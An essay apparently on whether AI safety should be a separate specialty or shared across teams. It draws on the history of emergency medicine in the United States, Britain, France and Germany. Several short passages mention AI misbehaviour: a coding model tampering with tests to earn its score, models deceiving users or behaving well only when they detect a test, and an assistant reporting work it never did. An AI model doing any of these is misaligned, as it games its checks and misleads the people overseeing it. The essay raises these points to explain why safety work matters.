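# A separate AI safety specialty or safety work in every team: what emergency medicine's two models show

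## Two ways to staff emergency care, and the parallel question in AI

Emergency medicine is the care of people who suddenly fall ill or get hurt and need treatment within minutes or hours. Countries have staffed it in two main ways. In the United States, Britain and similar systems, it is a specialty, with its own training programme, examination, certificate and posts. In Germany, and for a long time in France, anaesthetists, internists (specialists in internal medicine), surgeons and other specialists have treated emergencies alongside the rest of their work. Companies that build artificial intelligence face a similar choice. They can employ people whose only job is to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, make that work part of every engineer's job, or do some of both. Medicine has about fifty years of experience with its version of this choice, and some of it may apply to AI.

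### One patient in two systems

Suppose a woman finds her 82-year-old mother on the kitchen floor. The mother is awake but confused, her hip hurts, and she cannot say how she fell. She may have broken the hip. She may also have had a stroke, an irregular heartbeat, an infection or a bad reaction to a new tablet, any of which could explain both the fall and the confusion. Or she may have tripped and hit her head, and be confused because she is bleeding inside the skull. She is an undifferentiated patient, meaning that nobody has yet assigned her problem to a specialty.

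In the classic Anglo-American model, the daughter calls an ambulance, and paramedics check the patient's breathing, pulse and blood sugar, give any treatment that cannot wait, and drive her quickly to a hospital with an emergency department. There an emergency specialist takes charge of her care, whatever the cause turns out to be. That doctor orders the heart tracing, blood tests, hip X-ray and brain scan, then decides whether to send her home or admit her, and to which ward. *Emergency medicine* (McKee, Merkur and colleagues, 2020) describes this division of work between paramedics and the emergency department. The arrangement is fairly recent in Britain, where for most of the twentieth century a family doctor would have examined her and arranged a bed directly with a ward. By 2017, three-quarters of acute admissions in the United Kingdom came through the emergency department.

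In the classic Franco-German model, the daughter might well ring the family doctor first. According to *Anglo-American vs. Franco-German emergency medical services system* (2003), which defends the German arrangement, general practitioners see most urgent cases in their surgeries or at the patient's home, and few patients start at an emergency department. If the woman's life seems to be in danger, a doctor, often an anaesthetist, goes out and treats her on the kitchen floor and in the ambulance. McKee and colleagues describe such patients going straight from the scene to an operating theatre, an intensive care unit or a ward. The hospital's established specialties then take over.

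This model takes a patient with an obvious heart attack very directly to a cardiologist. For the woman on the kitchen floor, somebody has to guess the right specialty, because her hip and her confusion would be treated by different ones. *A review of published literature on emergency medicine training programs* explains that hospitals in this model tend to sort emergencies on arrival into specialty areas such as orthopaedics, general surgery or obstetrics. *The readiness of emergency and trauma care in low- and middle-income countries* describes an extreme case in Albania, where the main public hospital had six separate emergency rooms, one for each of six specialties. Albania is much poorer than Germany, and its hospital is no guide to the quality of German ones, but it shows what patients who don't clearly belong to one specialty face when a hospital divides all its emergency care this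 way.

### Two questions under one label

The two labels combine two largely unrelated questions. The first is whether the doctor goes to the patient or the patient is taken to the doctor. The second is whether the doctors who receive emergencies in the hospital have a specialty of their own.

The old contrast in transport has mostly gone. Rief, Auinger and colleagues (2023), in *Physician utilization in prehospital emergency medical services in Europe*, collected information on 32 European countries and found that 30 of them send doctors to emergencies. Britain is among the 30, since doctors fly with its helicopter services. The researchers also asked local experts and officials to classify their own systems as Franco-German, Anglo-American or hybrid. Respondents called 27 countries Franco-German and 14 Anglo-American, and in nine countries all three labels each applied somewhere in the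 country. The data are rough, because only half of the people approached replied and their answers sometimes contradicted the published literature. But the finding that nearly every country sends out some doctors does not depend on fine distinctions.

A country's approach to emergency transport also doesn't determine whether it makes emergency medicine a separate specialty. The European Society for Emergency Medicine (EUSEM) counted 16 countries on the European Union's official list of those with the specialty around 2019, and named the 12 that were missing. Comparing the list with the findings of Rief and colleagues shows that all four combinations of transport approach and specialty status exist.

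| | Specialty on the EU list | Specialty not on the EU list |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors go out to emergencies | Poland, Slovenia | Germany, Austria |
| Doctors mostly do not go out | Ireland | Cyprus |

Only the question about careers is relevant to AI, because only that question concerns specialisation. A study of whether doctors in ambulances save lives would not settle whether hospitals should have emergency specialists.

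### What a specialty is, and what Germany has instead

EUSEM defines emergency medicine as a "primary specialty", which a doctor enters directly rather than through another specialty. European Union rules require at least five years of training. EUSEM's *Emergency Medicine European Countries* (2020) lists six years of training for Britain, which has had the specialty since 1972, and five for Poland and Slovenia. The society's definition of the specialty covers undifferentiated patients of every age, from first assessment "until discharge or transfer to the care of another health care professional".

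An additional qualification is a shorter certificate that a doctor takes on top of an existing specialty. Germany has offered one in emergency medicine since 2018. The 2025 rules of one regional medical chamber, Ärztekammer Westfalen-Lippe's *Zusatz-Weiterbildung Klinische Akut- und Notfallmedizin* (2025), require recognition as a specialist in some field of direct patient care, then six months of intensive care, an 80-hour course and 24 months in an emergency department that serves all specialties. The holder learns to make the first diagnosis, start treatment and coordinate what the other specialties do next, which is close to what a British emergency specialist does. The two doctors differ more in their careers than in their daily work, because the German doctor remains a surgeon or an internist who has added emergency work, and can return to that specialty.

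Several countries have arrangements like this, usually called "supra-specialties". Switzerland's takes 18 months, and Austria adopted one in December 2024, according to EUSEM's *EMERGENCY MEDICINE is now a recognised supra-specialty in Austria* (2024). More broadly, countries have moved towards the full specialty. The *Review of the recognition process and impact in eight different countries* (2025) dates recognition to 1979 in the United States, 2005 in Belgium, 2023 in the Netherlands and 2024 in both Spain and Portugal. France has also created the specialty. Germany is still debating it. The motion before Berlin's medical delegates on 1 July 2026, Ärztekammer Berlin's *Einführung/Nichteinführung Fachärztin/Facharzt für klinische Akut- und Notfallmedizin* (2026), gave them a choice of whether to introduce the specialty.

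### What each side expects a specialty to do

The main argument for a generalist specialty is access. The woman with the sore hip and muddled speech has a doctor from the moment she arrives, because that doctor's job is to see patients who haven't yet been assigned to a specialty. No one has to establish that her problem is neurological before a doctor will see her.

Critics answer that the specialty weakens continuity. Emergency specialists pass every patient who needs a bed to another team, and each handover (the transfer of a patient, a finding or a responsibility from one team to another) is a chance to lose information or time. EUSEM's own definition includes this transfer. The Franco-German model also has handovers, from the doctor at the scene to the ward, and again if the ward turns out to be the wrong one. The dispute is therefore over which model has fewer handovers, and in which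 model they happen at worse moments.

Critics also expect emergency specialists and other doctors to lose touch with each other. Emergency specialists borrow nearly all their techniques, such as managing airways from anaesthesia, reading heart tracings from cardiology and setting bones from orthopaedics. If they take over the emergency department, the anaesthetists and cardiologists may stop coming and lose practice with the sickest new patients. The emergency specialists may also fall behind the fields they borrow from.

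McKee and colleagues report that defenders of the continental arrangement expect better results when the specialist for the affected organ leads from the start, while their opponents reply that most patients arrive with no such diagnosis and with several conditions that interact. Both can be right, because they tend to have different patients in mind. Major trauma, where an anaesthetist's skills matter most, makes up less than one per cent of attendances at British emergency departments. Ambulance crews can often recognise strokes and certain heart attacks, and many systems now have them take these patients past the nearest emergency department to a specialist unit. McKee and colleagues find that the improvement in outcomes outweighed the harm from the longer journey. Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is seldom so easy to identify early, so it is harder to send those patients straight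 to a specialist. Much of the argument therefore depends on how often someone can identify the problem correctly before choosing who should deal with it.

Few countries chose between the two models by weighing such arguments. McKee and colleagues attribute the models to circumstance, resources and history, and note that most countries now mix parts of both. The fact that a rich country has used one model for decades is therefore weak evidence that it chose well.

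### How developers make an AI model, and where safety work comes in

AI safety work is research, testing and engineering meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including work on whether the systems pursue the aims their developers intend. It happens at every stage of building models like those behind today's chatbots and coding assistants.

The first stage is pre-training, in which engineers train a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing and code. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the numbers to reduce the errors. The network learns a lot of language and facts this way, but it does not yet reliably do what a user asks. Safety work at this stage mostly concerns the data. For example, researchers may remove material that would help someone make a biological weapon.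 Security staff also have to protect the numbers, since anyone who copies them has the model.

In post-training, engineers shape the network's behaviour by training it on examples of good answers and then letting it attempt tasks. A person, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more common. Safety work and ordinary product work are hard to separate here, because the same training affects how useful the model is, which requests it refuses and whether it admits mistakes. Careless grading can reward harmful behaviour. For example, a coding model that earns its score whenever the tests pass may learn to tamper with the tests.

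An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, often run before release. Many evaluations measure ordinary skill. Safety evaluations test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and for bad conduct, such as deceiving the user or behaving well only when there are signs of a test. The results inform the release decision, which determines whether the company may deploy the model and on what conditions.

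Deployment makes the model available to users, and the model often has permission to run programs, send messages or spend money. Safety staff build filters for dangerous requests, watch for misuse, limit what the model can do without a person's approval, and investigate when something goes wrong.

### Three levels of the AI question

"Should AI safety be a specialty?" can mean three things. The first is whether AI safety should be a profession with common training, an examination and a certificate that employers everywhere accept, as emergency medicine is. The second is whether a company should have a dedicated safety team whose staff, budget and managers are devoted only to AI safety. The third is whether the people who train models and build products should do safety work as part of their ordinary jobs (distributed safety work). A company can also combine the last two, with a central safety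 unit and safety duties or safety staff inside the other teams.

In hospitals, each of these levels can exist without the others. Germany has no emergency specialty, but it has the unit, since the Westfalen-Lippe rules send doctors for two years to emergency departments that serve all specialties. A surgeon in Chicago who sees a visitor collapse in the corridor has a duty to start resuscitation, even if the hospital has emergency specialists. Most of the medical evidence concerns the profession, while an AI developer drawing up its organisation chart is choosing between a unit and a duty, so the evidence can settle only so much. If certified emergency specialists do better than visiting surgeons, that might be because of their training or because they are in the department all day. Only the second explanation would help much in deciding whether to set up a team.

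Emergency medicine can inform AI safety where a cause known to produce an effect in hospitals is also present at an AI developer. Both fields are young, deal with danger and cut across older disciplines, but the same is true of firefighting and aircraft maintenance, so these similarities alone don't show that a lesson transfers. Suppose that in testing, a coding assistant reports finishing work that it has not done. The fault might lie in the pre-training data, in a grader that rewarded confident reports, in the product team's instructions, or in the test. Four teams each have a reason to think that the problem belongs to another. The woman on the kitchen floor is in the same position, because someone has to find the cause before any specialist will take on the problem. In both settings, handovers also lose information when the person who knows something is not the person who acts on it,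 and engineers, like anaesthetists, lose skills that they don't practise.

Other parts of the problem have no such counterpart. The hospital did not cause the woman's fall, and the emergency specialist and the surgeon both want her to recover. An AI developer builds the system it examines and earns money by releasing it. Its safety team may therefore have to oppose colleagues whose plans depend on the release, a conflict that emergency medicine has much less experience with.

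## How emergency medicine became a specialty in the United States and Britain

In both the United States and Britain, emergency medicine began with a few doctors who took full-time jobs in emergency rooms because hospitals could not staff those rooms properly any other way. Neither country started with a plan for a new specialty, and most of the training, examinations and certificates came later. In the United States, official recognition came 18 years after the first group of full-time emergency doctors started work.

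### The rota and why it failed

Before 1960, nurses and residents (qualified doctors still training in a specialty) ran most American emergency rooms and called a senior doctor when they thought they needed one (Merritt, 2009, *The Rise of Emergency Medicine in the Sixties*). Some hospitals put senior doctors on a rota. At St. Luke's in Wisconsin, 29 doctors volunteered to be on call one day in every 29. Other hospitals made doctors from every specialty take a turn, and EP Monthly's *History Repeating* gives the example of a patient who had an asthma attack on the obstetrician's day. Undertakers often provided the ambulances because they had suitable vehicles (Columbia University, 2016).

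A rota like this could work while patients were few and most doctors were generalists. According to EP Monthly, 75 to 80 per cent of new American doctors went into general practice in the 1930s, but only about 15 per cent did by 1968. Families were also moving to the suburbs and losing touch with their old doctors. More and more of them went to the emergency room, often with problems that were not urgent.

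The specialists on the rota, meanwhile, were less and less suited to the work. Merritt notes that many pathologists, radiologists, dermatologists and psychiatrists had almost no clinical experience beyond medical school. Once hospitals excused some of them, others felt entitled to be excused too. The work then fell to residents, and some surgical residents spent up to 18 months of their training running the emergency room. At the University of Chicago in the early 1970s, the surgical residents refused to go back for a second tour.

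The rota required everyone to do work that few had the skills for and that helped nobody's career. Its failure is a warning to any AI developer that shares out safety work under the same conditions. It is much weaker evidence against sharing the work among engineers who know how to do it and are promoted for doing it well.

### The first full-time doctors

In 1952, nine years before Alexandria had a full-time emergency doctor, Maurice Ellis became the first full-time consultant (a senior hospital specialist) in "casualty", the old British name for the emergency department, at the General Infirmary in Leeds. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM) starts its chronology of the specialty with his appointment. Hospitals sometimes created such posts to protect themselves rather than to help patients. Bourns (1962), the surgeon in charge of casualty in Bristol, said in his lecture *Casualty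 Surgeon* that hospital committees wanted to be "covered from criticism" and to have someone on whom they could "shed responsibility".

The American model came from Alexandria, Virginia, just outside Washington. Its hospital had 190 beds, 18,000 emergency visits a year and a three-bed emergency room in the basement. In 1958 it had nine residents for 20 positions. Nurses telephoned doctors, who often finished seeing their own patients before calling back. Merritt recounts that the hospital tried compulsory shifts for senior doctors, who could not keep them up, and then considered using medical students. The administrator thought the emergency room might have to close.

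In June 1961 James Mills, a general practitioner and president of the hospital's medical staff, recruited three other general practitioners to give up their practices and work only in the emergency room. They signed a five-year contract to cover it day and night, working 12-hour shifts for five days and then taking five days off. They earned more than they had in private practice and worked 42 to 56 hours a week instead of 60. The city paid for uninsured patients. The number of patients doubled in the first year.

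Local doctors feared that the four would take their patients, and the surgeons were especially suspicious. Mills and his colleagues therefore accepted strict limits under what became known as the Alexandria Plan. They treated patients who had a private doctor only at that doctor's request, gave no continuing treatment and did no surgery. They sent their own former patients to other doctors for follow-up. In Alexandria, the handover that critics now object to was one of the conditions for being allowed to do the job.

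The American Medical Association (AMA), the main national body for doctors, described the plan in a 1966 handbook. By the 1970s there were an estimated 425 to 450 full-time groups, with about 2,200 doctors in total. Most of the hospitals that copied Alexandria were small or medium-sized. Teaching hospitals already had residents to staff their emergency rooms, so they kept using them and handled the crowds by sorting patients by urgency and opening more outpatient clinics. Merritt argues that the teaching hospitals' resistance delayed the specialty.

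### Associations, residencies and departments

In 1968 emergency doctors from several states founded the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP). The scattered groups now had an organisation that could negotiate for them, but they did not yet have their own residencies, textbooks or examinations.

The first residency, a training programme for qualified doctors, opened at the University of Cincinnati in 1970. Its hospital was seeing more than 100,000 emergency patients a year, and the public and the faculty were complaining about the care. Zink, in *A Brief History of Emergency Medicine Residency Training*, says that the internist in charge, Herbert Flessa, hoped a training programme would put more residents in the emergency department. The AMA reluctantly approved it, but only as a family practice programme with a special certificate. Bruce Janiak, the first resident, spent only two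 of his 24 months in the emergency department, partly because almost nobody there could teach him. The Medical College of Pennsylvania has a rival claim to being first. *Emergency Medicine as an Academic Discipline* (1977) also dates that college's programme to 1970, although Zink says its first resident started in 1971.

A residency still depended on the goodwill of other departments, which controlled the teaching posts and the money. In October 1971 the University of Southern California gave emergency medicine its own academic department, the first at an American medical school, under the obstetrician Gail Anderson. Its teaching hospital was treating about a thousand emergency patients a day. By 1975 the country had 31 residencies, but few were at the most famous medical schools. According to Drexel University's *The Birth of Emergency Medicine*, hospital administrators were among the strongest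 supporters of the new programmes because they wanted doctors who could run their emergency departments.

### Why the jobs came before the science

New medical services usually follow scientific discoveries, but Zink writes that "public demand, more than science," created the specialty of emergency medicine. The sociologist Andrew Abbott offers a way to explain this in *The System of Professions* (1988). He argues that professions compete for jurisdiction, the accepted right to deal with a particular kind of problem. They make their claims in the workplace, in public opinion and in law, and a group can win in one long before it wins in the others.

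Emergency doctors first established themselves in the workplace, where their rivals were weak. Surgeons and internists formally controlled the emergency room, but many of them avoided working in it. An administrator with gaps in the rota needed a competent doctor overnight, and could see whether complaints fell without needing a theory of emergency care. Mills and his colleagues were already licensed doctors, so the law was no obstacle.

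Scientific knowledge matters more when a group has to defend its work against rivals. *The professions as an object of study* (2008) quotes Abbott's view that any occupation can obtain a licence or write a code of ethics, but only one with abstract knowledge can redefine its problems and "defend them from interlopers". This fits the American sequence quite well. Community hospitals hired emergency doctors without asking whether they had a science of their own, but the question became serious when those doctors wanted university departments and a certificate equal to a surgeon's. However, Abbott was mostly explaining competition between professions. The rivals here were all doctors, who could bargain over training and committee seats and largely settled the matter that way.

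AI developers can also create safety jobs before anyone agrees on a science of AI safety. But crowds of patients showed that emergency doctors were needed, while a company with too few safety staff may see no sign of the shortage until something goes wrong.

### The American fight for recognition

A new American specialty needed approval from the AMA's Council on Medical Education and from the American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS), the umbrella organisation for the boards that certify specialists. Merritt lists the five things that the ABMS required:

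- major new concepts in medical science
- a distinct and well-defined field of practice
- doctors who could demonstrate special knowledge of it
- a plan for training
- broad professional support

Emergency medicine had jobs, supporters and training programmes. It was weakest on the new science.

In 1976 ACEP set up the American Board of Emergency Medicine (ABEM) to examine and certify emergency doctors. ABEM applied to become a primary board, with the same standing as the boards for surgery or paediatrics. The AMA's council approved the application, according to ABEM's own history (2025), but the ABMS's delegates rejected it in September 1977 by 100 votes to 5. EP Monthly's *1978* and the journal article *Emergency Medicine History and Expansion into the Future* both give that count.

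The delegates were protecting their access to emergency departments as well as a scientific standard. Benson Munger, ABEM's first executive director, recalls that the other 22 boards controlled the emergency departments of teaching hospitals, where they trained their own residents, and did not want to give up that control. Before the vote, ACEP and ABEM representatives visited all 22 boards to make their case. According to ACEP Now's *The Long Road to the Recognition of Emergency Medicine* (2018), they were asked, among other things, how they could guarantee that other specialties would still be able to train residents in emergency departments.

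After the defeat, the ABMS brought about 13 interested boards together in Chicago. Many of them thought emergency medicine belonged inside the existing specialties. John Wiegenstein, ACEP's first president, then asked each representative how much time an emergency medicine trainee should spend on that representative's specialty. The answers added up to 15 years according to ACEP Now, which interviewed Munger, and to more than 20 according to Munger's own article. No doctor could train for that long. Each specialty had asked for an amount that seemed reasonable on its own, so somebody had to decide how much of each field an emergency doctor needed.

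Munger says that after that, nobody suggested making emergency medicine a subspecialty. He also points out that the ABMS had not yet thought of a subspecialty shared by several specialties, which exists today. If it had been available in 1977, the United States might have ended up with something closer to Germany's additional qualification.

The boards agreed instead on a "modified conjoint board". ABEM would examine and certify doctors much as a primary board did, but representatives of other specialties would have seats on it. Some younger emergency doctors rebelled against the idea, while the negotiators saw it as a first step. The sponsoring boards had to sign the new rules by the end of December 1978, so Wiegenstein flew to Oregon, Vermont and Canada to collect signatures. The vote was still delayed from March to September 1979. This time the ABMS approved emergency medicine as the country's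 23rd specialty. *We Dissent!* (Gaddis, 2022) calls the vote almost unanimous.

ABEM held its first examinations in 1980. On 21 September 1989 the ABMS voted unanimously to make ABEM a primary board, which ended the conjoint arrangement. Their seats on the conjoint board had given the other specialties ten years to watch how emergency medicine trained its doctors, and this probably made its independence easier to accept.

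### Whose patients, and whose knowledge?

Doctors continued to argue over who should treat which patients after emergency medicine was recognized as a specialty. In December 1979, less than three months after the vote, San Francisco General Hospital decided to close its emergency medicine residency. Synapse's *This Date in UCSF History* (1980) interviewed the senior doctors involved. Donald Trunkey, the chief of surgery, called emergency doctors "glorified paramedics" and said surgeons were better at treating injuries. He was content to leave them the patients with everyday complaints, whom he estimated at 80 per cent of the total. Melvin Cheitlin, the acting chief of medicine, said most internists considered themselves better qualified to treat those patients. Donald Fink, a family doctor and the chief of staff, thought such patients should not be in an emergency room at all.

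Together, these objections left the emergency doctor with hardly any patients, but the hospital still needed someone to run the emergency room. Trunkey said the hospital had hired a full-time director in 1976 because residents had been working there without enough supervision. He said it had offered the residency as a "perk" to attract the director. He expected the hospital to be back in the same position within three years.

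The programme also had faults. Two resignations had left it with one and a half full-time teachers, and an accrediting committee found too little staff, supervision and institutional support. The university had put none of its own money into the programme, so its weakness was partly the result of the opposition.

The other main objection was that emergency medicine had no body of knowledge of its own, because it borrowed its techniques and had no organ to study as cardiologists study the heart. Gaddis retells a 1977 conversation in which Daniel Tosteson, a dean at the University of Chicago, told the emergency physician Peter Rosen that there was no "biology" of emergency medicine. Tosteson said that if he had a heart attack, he would want a cardiologist. Rosen asked how Tosteson would know he was having one, and Tosteson said he would know by the chest pain. Rosen then asked what would happen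 if the main symptom was nausea.

The story comes from Rosen's own recollection in 2003. His reply shows that somebody has to recognise the heart attack before a cardiologist can treat it, but a good internist might recognise it too. Rosen made a fuller case in a 1979 essay, "The Biology of Emergency Medicine". According to the teaching website ALiEM, he thought the hardest thing to teach residents was to "assume the worst even if statistically improbable". A doctor would normally start with the most likely cause of a patient's nausea, perhaps a stomach bug, but an emergency doctor first rules out the causes that could kill the patient soon. The specialty's claim to its own knowledge therefore rested on how to reason about patients who don't yet have a diagnosis, and the facts about each organ could still come from other fields.

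Rosen's essay helped to define the field, but it appeared in July 1979, after the negotiators had worked out their compromise over seats. It can therefore explain little of the change from 100–5 against to near-unanimity in favour, which the compromise explains much better.

### Britain: posts first, independence last

Britain took many of the same steps in a different order.

| Step | United States | Britain |
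|---|---|---|
| First full-time emergency doctors | 1961 | 1952 |
| National association | 1968 | 1967 |
| First specialist training posts | 1970 | 1976 |
| First university department or chair | 1971 | 1990 |
| Official recognition | 1979 | 1972 |
| First specialty examination | 1980 | 1983 |
| Fully independent professional body | 1989 | 2008 |

British casualty departments had the same staffing trouble as American ones. In the 1950s the posts were unpopular, and general practitioners and junior surgeons worked in the departments by rota, according to Tercier's review of Henry Guly's *A history of accident and emergency medicine, 1948–2004*. In 1962 a report by Sir Harry Platt recommended the new name "accident and emergency". Orthopaedic surgeons, general surgeons and anaesthetists then competed to lead the service.

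Doctors already working in British casualty departments formed the Casualty Surgeons Association, which first met in 1967. All ten who attended had surgical backgrounds, but they argued that their patients included children and people with medical, psychiatric and social problems, and that no existing specialty covered them all. They had little research to cite; *Emergency Medicine great papers from the Summer of Love to 2017* found few papers on the subject from the late 1960s, and gives a 1967 *Lancet* article on ice cream van accidents as an example from the period.

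The government could act without waiting for the research because the National Health Service employed the doctors. In November 1971 the minister responsible, Sir Keith Joseph, told Parliament that he could not say exactly how many consultants worked full time in emergency departments, because the field was not a recognised specialty. Hansard's *HC Deb 29 November 1971 vol 827 c40W* (1971) also records his plan for up to 30 new consultant posts, which he called "partly experimental". The posts were established in 1972, and RCEM treats them as the creation of the specialty. By 2001 Britain had just under 500 such consultants. An AI company is closer to Joseph's position than to Mills's, because it can decide on its own to set up a safety team.

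The new consultants did not control their own training, however. A committee under the existing medical and surgical training bodies began to oversee it in 1975, and Edinburgh's college of surgeons ran the first specialty examination in 1983. Emergency doctors gained a faculty in 1993 to take charge of academic matters and training, but it had six "parent" colleges, representing surgeons, physicians and anaesthetists. Like the American conjoint board, the faculty gave emergency medicine a formal institution that older specialties still helped to run.

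The faculty first held its own specialty examination in 1996. It later became the College of Emergency Medicine and petitioned with the doctors' association for a royal charter (reproduced in RCEM, 2021). The charter came in 2008, 36 years after emergency medicine became a specialty in Britain, and merged the two bodies into one independent college. The college's officers wrote in *The College of Emergency Medicine 2008* that an overwhelming majority of members had asked for the merger "a long, long time ago".

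## How France and Germany managed without the specialty, and what changed

In the United States and Britain, emergency doctors moved into emergency rooms that other specialties had neglected. French and German hospitals neglected their emergency rooms too, but anaesthetists and their colleagues there had put their effort into a service that sends doctors to patients. That service worked well enough, and had the support of enough powerful specialties, to delay a specialty in emergency medicine by decades. France created one in 2015. In Germany, the Berlin Medical Chamber studied the idea for two years and voted it down in July 2026.

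### How the doctor reaches the patient

The French service is the SAMU (*service d'aide médicale urgente*, or urgent medical aid service). There is roughly one for each département, an administrative area about the size of an English county, and people reach it by dialling 15. An assistant takes the address and the main complaint, then passes medical calls to a doctor in the same control room. The doctor questions the caller, then gives advice or sends a general practitioner, an ordinary ambulance, a fire crew with first-aid training, or a SMUR, a mobile intensive care team with a doctor, a nurse and a driver. The SMUR doctor treats the patient at the scene and reports to the control room, which finds a bed in a suitable unit.

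Anaesthetists built much of the French system. In the mid-1950s, doctors in Paris began travelling with polio patients who needed breathing machines while being moved between hospitals. Louis Lareng, an anaesthetist in Toulouse, set up the first SAMU in 1968, and a 1986 law gave the service a national legal basis.

In Germany, callers dial 112 and speak to a dispatcher, who is usually not a doctor. The dispatcher checks the caller's report against a list of danger signs, such as unconsciousness, severe breathlessness or chest pain. If one applies, the dispatcher sends an ambulance with paramedics and a separate car with an emergency doctor, the *Notarzt*, who meets them at the scene. This "rendezvous" system saves doctors' time, because a doctor who finds a stable patient can go on to the next call while the paramedics take the patient to hospital. The Notarzt may come from any of several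 specialties and often has an ordinary hospital post as well. The work requires a certificate, which is separate from the additional qualification for hospital emergency departments.

Both services suit a patient whose danger is obvious over the telephone. The 82-year-old on the kitchen floor is harder for them because, if she is breathing and talking, the French doctor or the German dispatcher may well send an ordinary ambulance. It would take her to the part of the system that traditionally had the least experienced staff.

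### Who worked in the hospital emergency room

French hospitals left their emergency rooms largely to junior doctors and general practitioners. In a 1989 report to the council that advises the French government on economic and social questions, the surgeon Adolphe Steg complained that emergency patients too often saw only inexperienced doctors. He wanted senior doctors on site day and night.

German hospitals traditionally had no single emergency room. Surgery and internal medicine each received their own patients, and many hospitals combined them in a central emergency department only in recent decades. Trainees from other specialties still do much of the work there, according to *Facharztweiterbildung Notfallmedizin* (2026), a position paper by bvmd, Germany's national association of medical students. They come on short rotations, mostly early in their training. Many emergency departments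 still lack a specialist outside normal working hours, especially in hospitals with a lower level of care. The students want an emergency medicine specialty, so they have a reason to stress the gaps. But Lutz Fritsche, a hospital executive who argued against the specialty in Berlin, granted that its trainees would stay longer and need less time to settle in.

A gap like this had given James Mills and his colleagues their chance in Alexandria, but in Germany other doctors already did the attractive parts of the work. Anaesthetists had resuscitation and a large share of the Notarzt service. BDA and DGAI's *Einführung eines Facharztes / einer Fachärztin für Klinische Akut- und Notfallmedizin* (2026), a joint statement by the two main anaesthetists' associations, still lists emergency medicine as one of the five branches of anaesthesiology, next to anaesthesia, intensive care, pain medicine and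 palliative medicine. Surgeons and internists took the admissions, which filled their wards and gave their juniors practice. General practitioners saw most of the minor cases. A new specialist would have had to take work from each of these groups.

In 2003, Wolfgang Dick, an anaesthetist in Mainz, defended this division of labour in *Anglo-American vs. Franco-German emergency medical services system* against the charge that the continental system had serious drawbacks compared with the American one. He wrote that German patients see a doctor sooner, either a general practitioner or a Notarzt, and that few go first to an emergency department. If that is right, hospitals have little work for a doctor who specialises in patients nobody has yet assessed.

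The argument depends on how many people go straight to hospital, and that number has grown. French emergency departments recorded about 10 million visits in 1996 and about 22 million in 2019. German departments now treat 20 million patients a year, Ulrike von Arnim told the Berlin delegates in May 2026, and the figures for Berlin amount to one inhabitant in three. Von Arnim runs the emergency department of a large hospital in Neukölln and spoke in favour of the specialty, Ärztekammer Berlin reported. Even so, numbers this large are hard to reconcile with a system in which few patients start at the emergency department.

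### France creates the specialty in two steps

In 2004 France introduced a diploma in emergency medicine that doctors took on top of training in another field, often general practice. General practitioners could also qualify through an older university course. Doctors who took either route worked full time in emergency care but formally belonged to another field. Germany's emergency doctors are in roughly the same position today.

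A decree of November 2015 created a full specialty diploma in emergency medicine, and the first 461 trainees started in 2017. Trainees choose the specialty straight after medical school and spend four years working in emergency departments, with SMUR teams, in the SAMU control room and on other wards. France kept its practice of sending doctors out to patients, but gave the job to the same specialists who staff the emergency department.

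Critics warned that a specialty which excluded general practitioners would leave emergency departments short of doctors, since general practitioners had been doing so much of the work. The fear was reasonable, because France has more than 600 emergency departments, so 461 trainees came to less than one per department, and the first of them did not finish until 2021. Doctors already working in the departments could stay, but the new diploma replaced the supplementary one, so young general practitioners who became interested in emergency work no longer had the same easy way in.

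Shortages did follow, and in May 2022 the emergency doctors' association Samu-Urgences de France listed about 120 departments that had cut back their services or were preparing to. Bordeaux's university hospital began requiring patients to call 15 before coming in at night, and that summer the government let other hospitals restrict access in the same way. By the end of 2023 the shortage had reached the SMUR teams, which France had always staffed most generously, and the government allowed them to go out in some cases with a nurse on board and a doctor available only by phone.

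It is hard to say how much of this the new specialty caused. The pandemic had exhausted hospital staff, nurses as well as doctors were leaving, and a cut in emergency doctors' clinical hours a few years earlier meant each department needed more doctors. The timing still fits the critics' warning, because the old route closed before the new one had produced many specialists. Any employer, including an AI company, takes the same risk if it reserves a job for a new kind of specialist before it has enough of them.

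In May 2026, a delegate in Berlin asked whether other countries had seen harmful effects after introducing the specialty. Julian Veelken, who belonged to the group that favoured it, cited France and said he knew of no negative reports from there. That may be a fair remark about the diploma, but it leaves out the staffing crisis that followed, which a German hospital planner would want to know about.

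### Germany's compromise

In Germany, medical chambers set the rules for training. They are self-governing bodies that every doctor has to join. There are 17, two in North Rhine-Westphalia and one in each of the other states. The federal chamber publishes model rules, but each state chamber decides what to adopt. A single state can therefore try out a new qualification, but opponents of the qualification can argue that the question should be decided nationally.

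In February 2011 Berlin's medical chamber, the Ärztekammer Berlin, set up a working group to find a lasting improvement in the qualifications of the city's emergency doctors. The chamber records that the result was an additional qualification "instead of" a specialty. Berlin was the first to introduce it, in 2015, and it entered the national model rules in 2018.

The DIVI, an umbrella group for intensive care and emergency medicine, and the DGINA, the society of hospital emergency doctors, had drafted the national version, with the federal chamber as moderator. The draft met resistance. Heilpraxisnet's *Der Ärztetag beschließt eine neue Zusatzweiterbildung für Mediziner* quotes André Gries, an advocate of the draft, as saying that the large and traditionally strong specialties first had to learn that nobody was giving up core skills. According to DIVI, Gries expected the states to need another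 one or two years to put the qualification into practice, after more than a decade of discussion.

Gries's reassurance explains much of the qualification's form. Because an internist who earns it remains an internist, the internal medicine department keeps its claim on the patients and can take the doctor back. The older specialties gave up very little, which is probably why they accepted the compromise. The doctor, however, needs seven or eight years of training in all, most of it in a field they may not want to practise.

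### The Berlin inquiry

In April 2024 Berlin's delegates asked for a second working group, this time on a full specialty. Its 17 members met six times between August 2024 and November 2025. The chamber's board had told them to collect the arguments on both sides with an open mind. Their final report, Ärztekammer Berlin's *Abschlussbericht des Arbeitskreises „Fachärztin/Facharzt für klinische Akut und Notfallmedizin“* (20 January 2026), therefore lists arguments for and against under nine headings and makes no recommendation.

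Several facts count both for and against a specialty. The report lists five years of specialty training as an advantage because it is shorter than a first specialty plus the additional qualification, and as a drawback because it is longer than the additional qualification alone. Which comparison applies depends on whether the doctor is a new graduate or already a surgeon. A specialty would also be expensive to set up, but supporters expected savings later because departments could manage with fewer staff. Some delegates voted against it mainly because of those savings.

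The working group also ran an online survey from July to September 2025. The 102 respondents were 24 doctors authorised to teach the additional qualification, 45 specialists who held it and 33 still training for it. More than nine in ten worked in an emergency department. Half were internists and about a quarter were anaesthetists.

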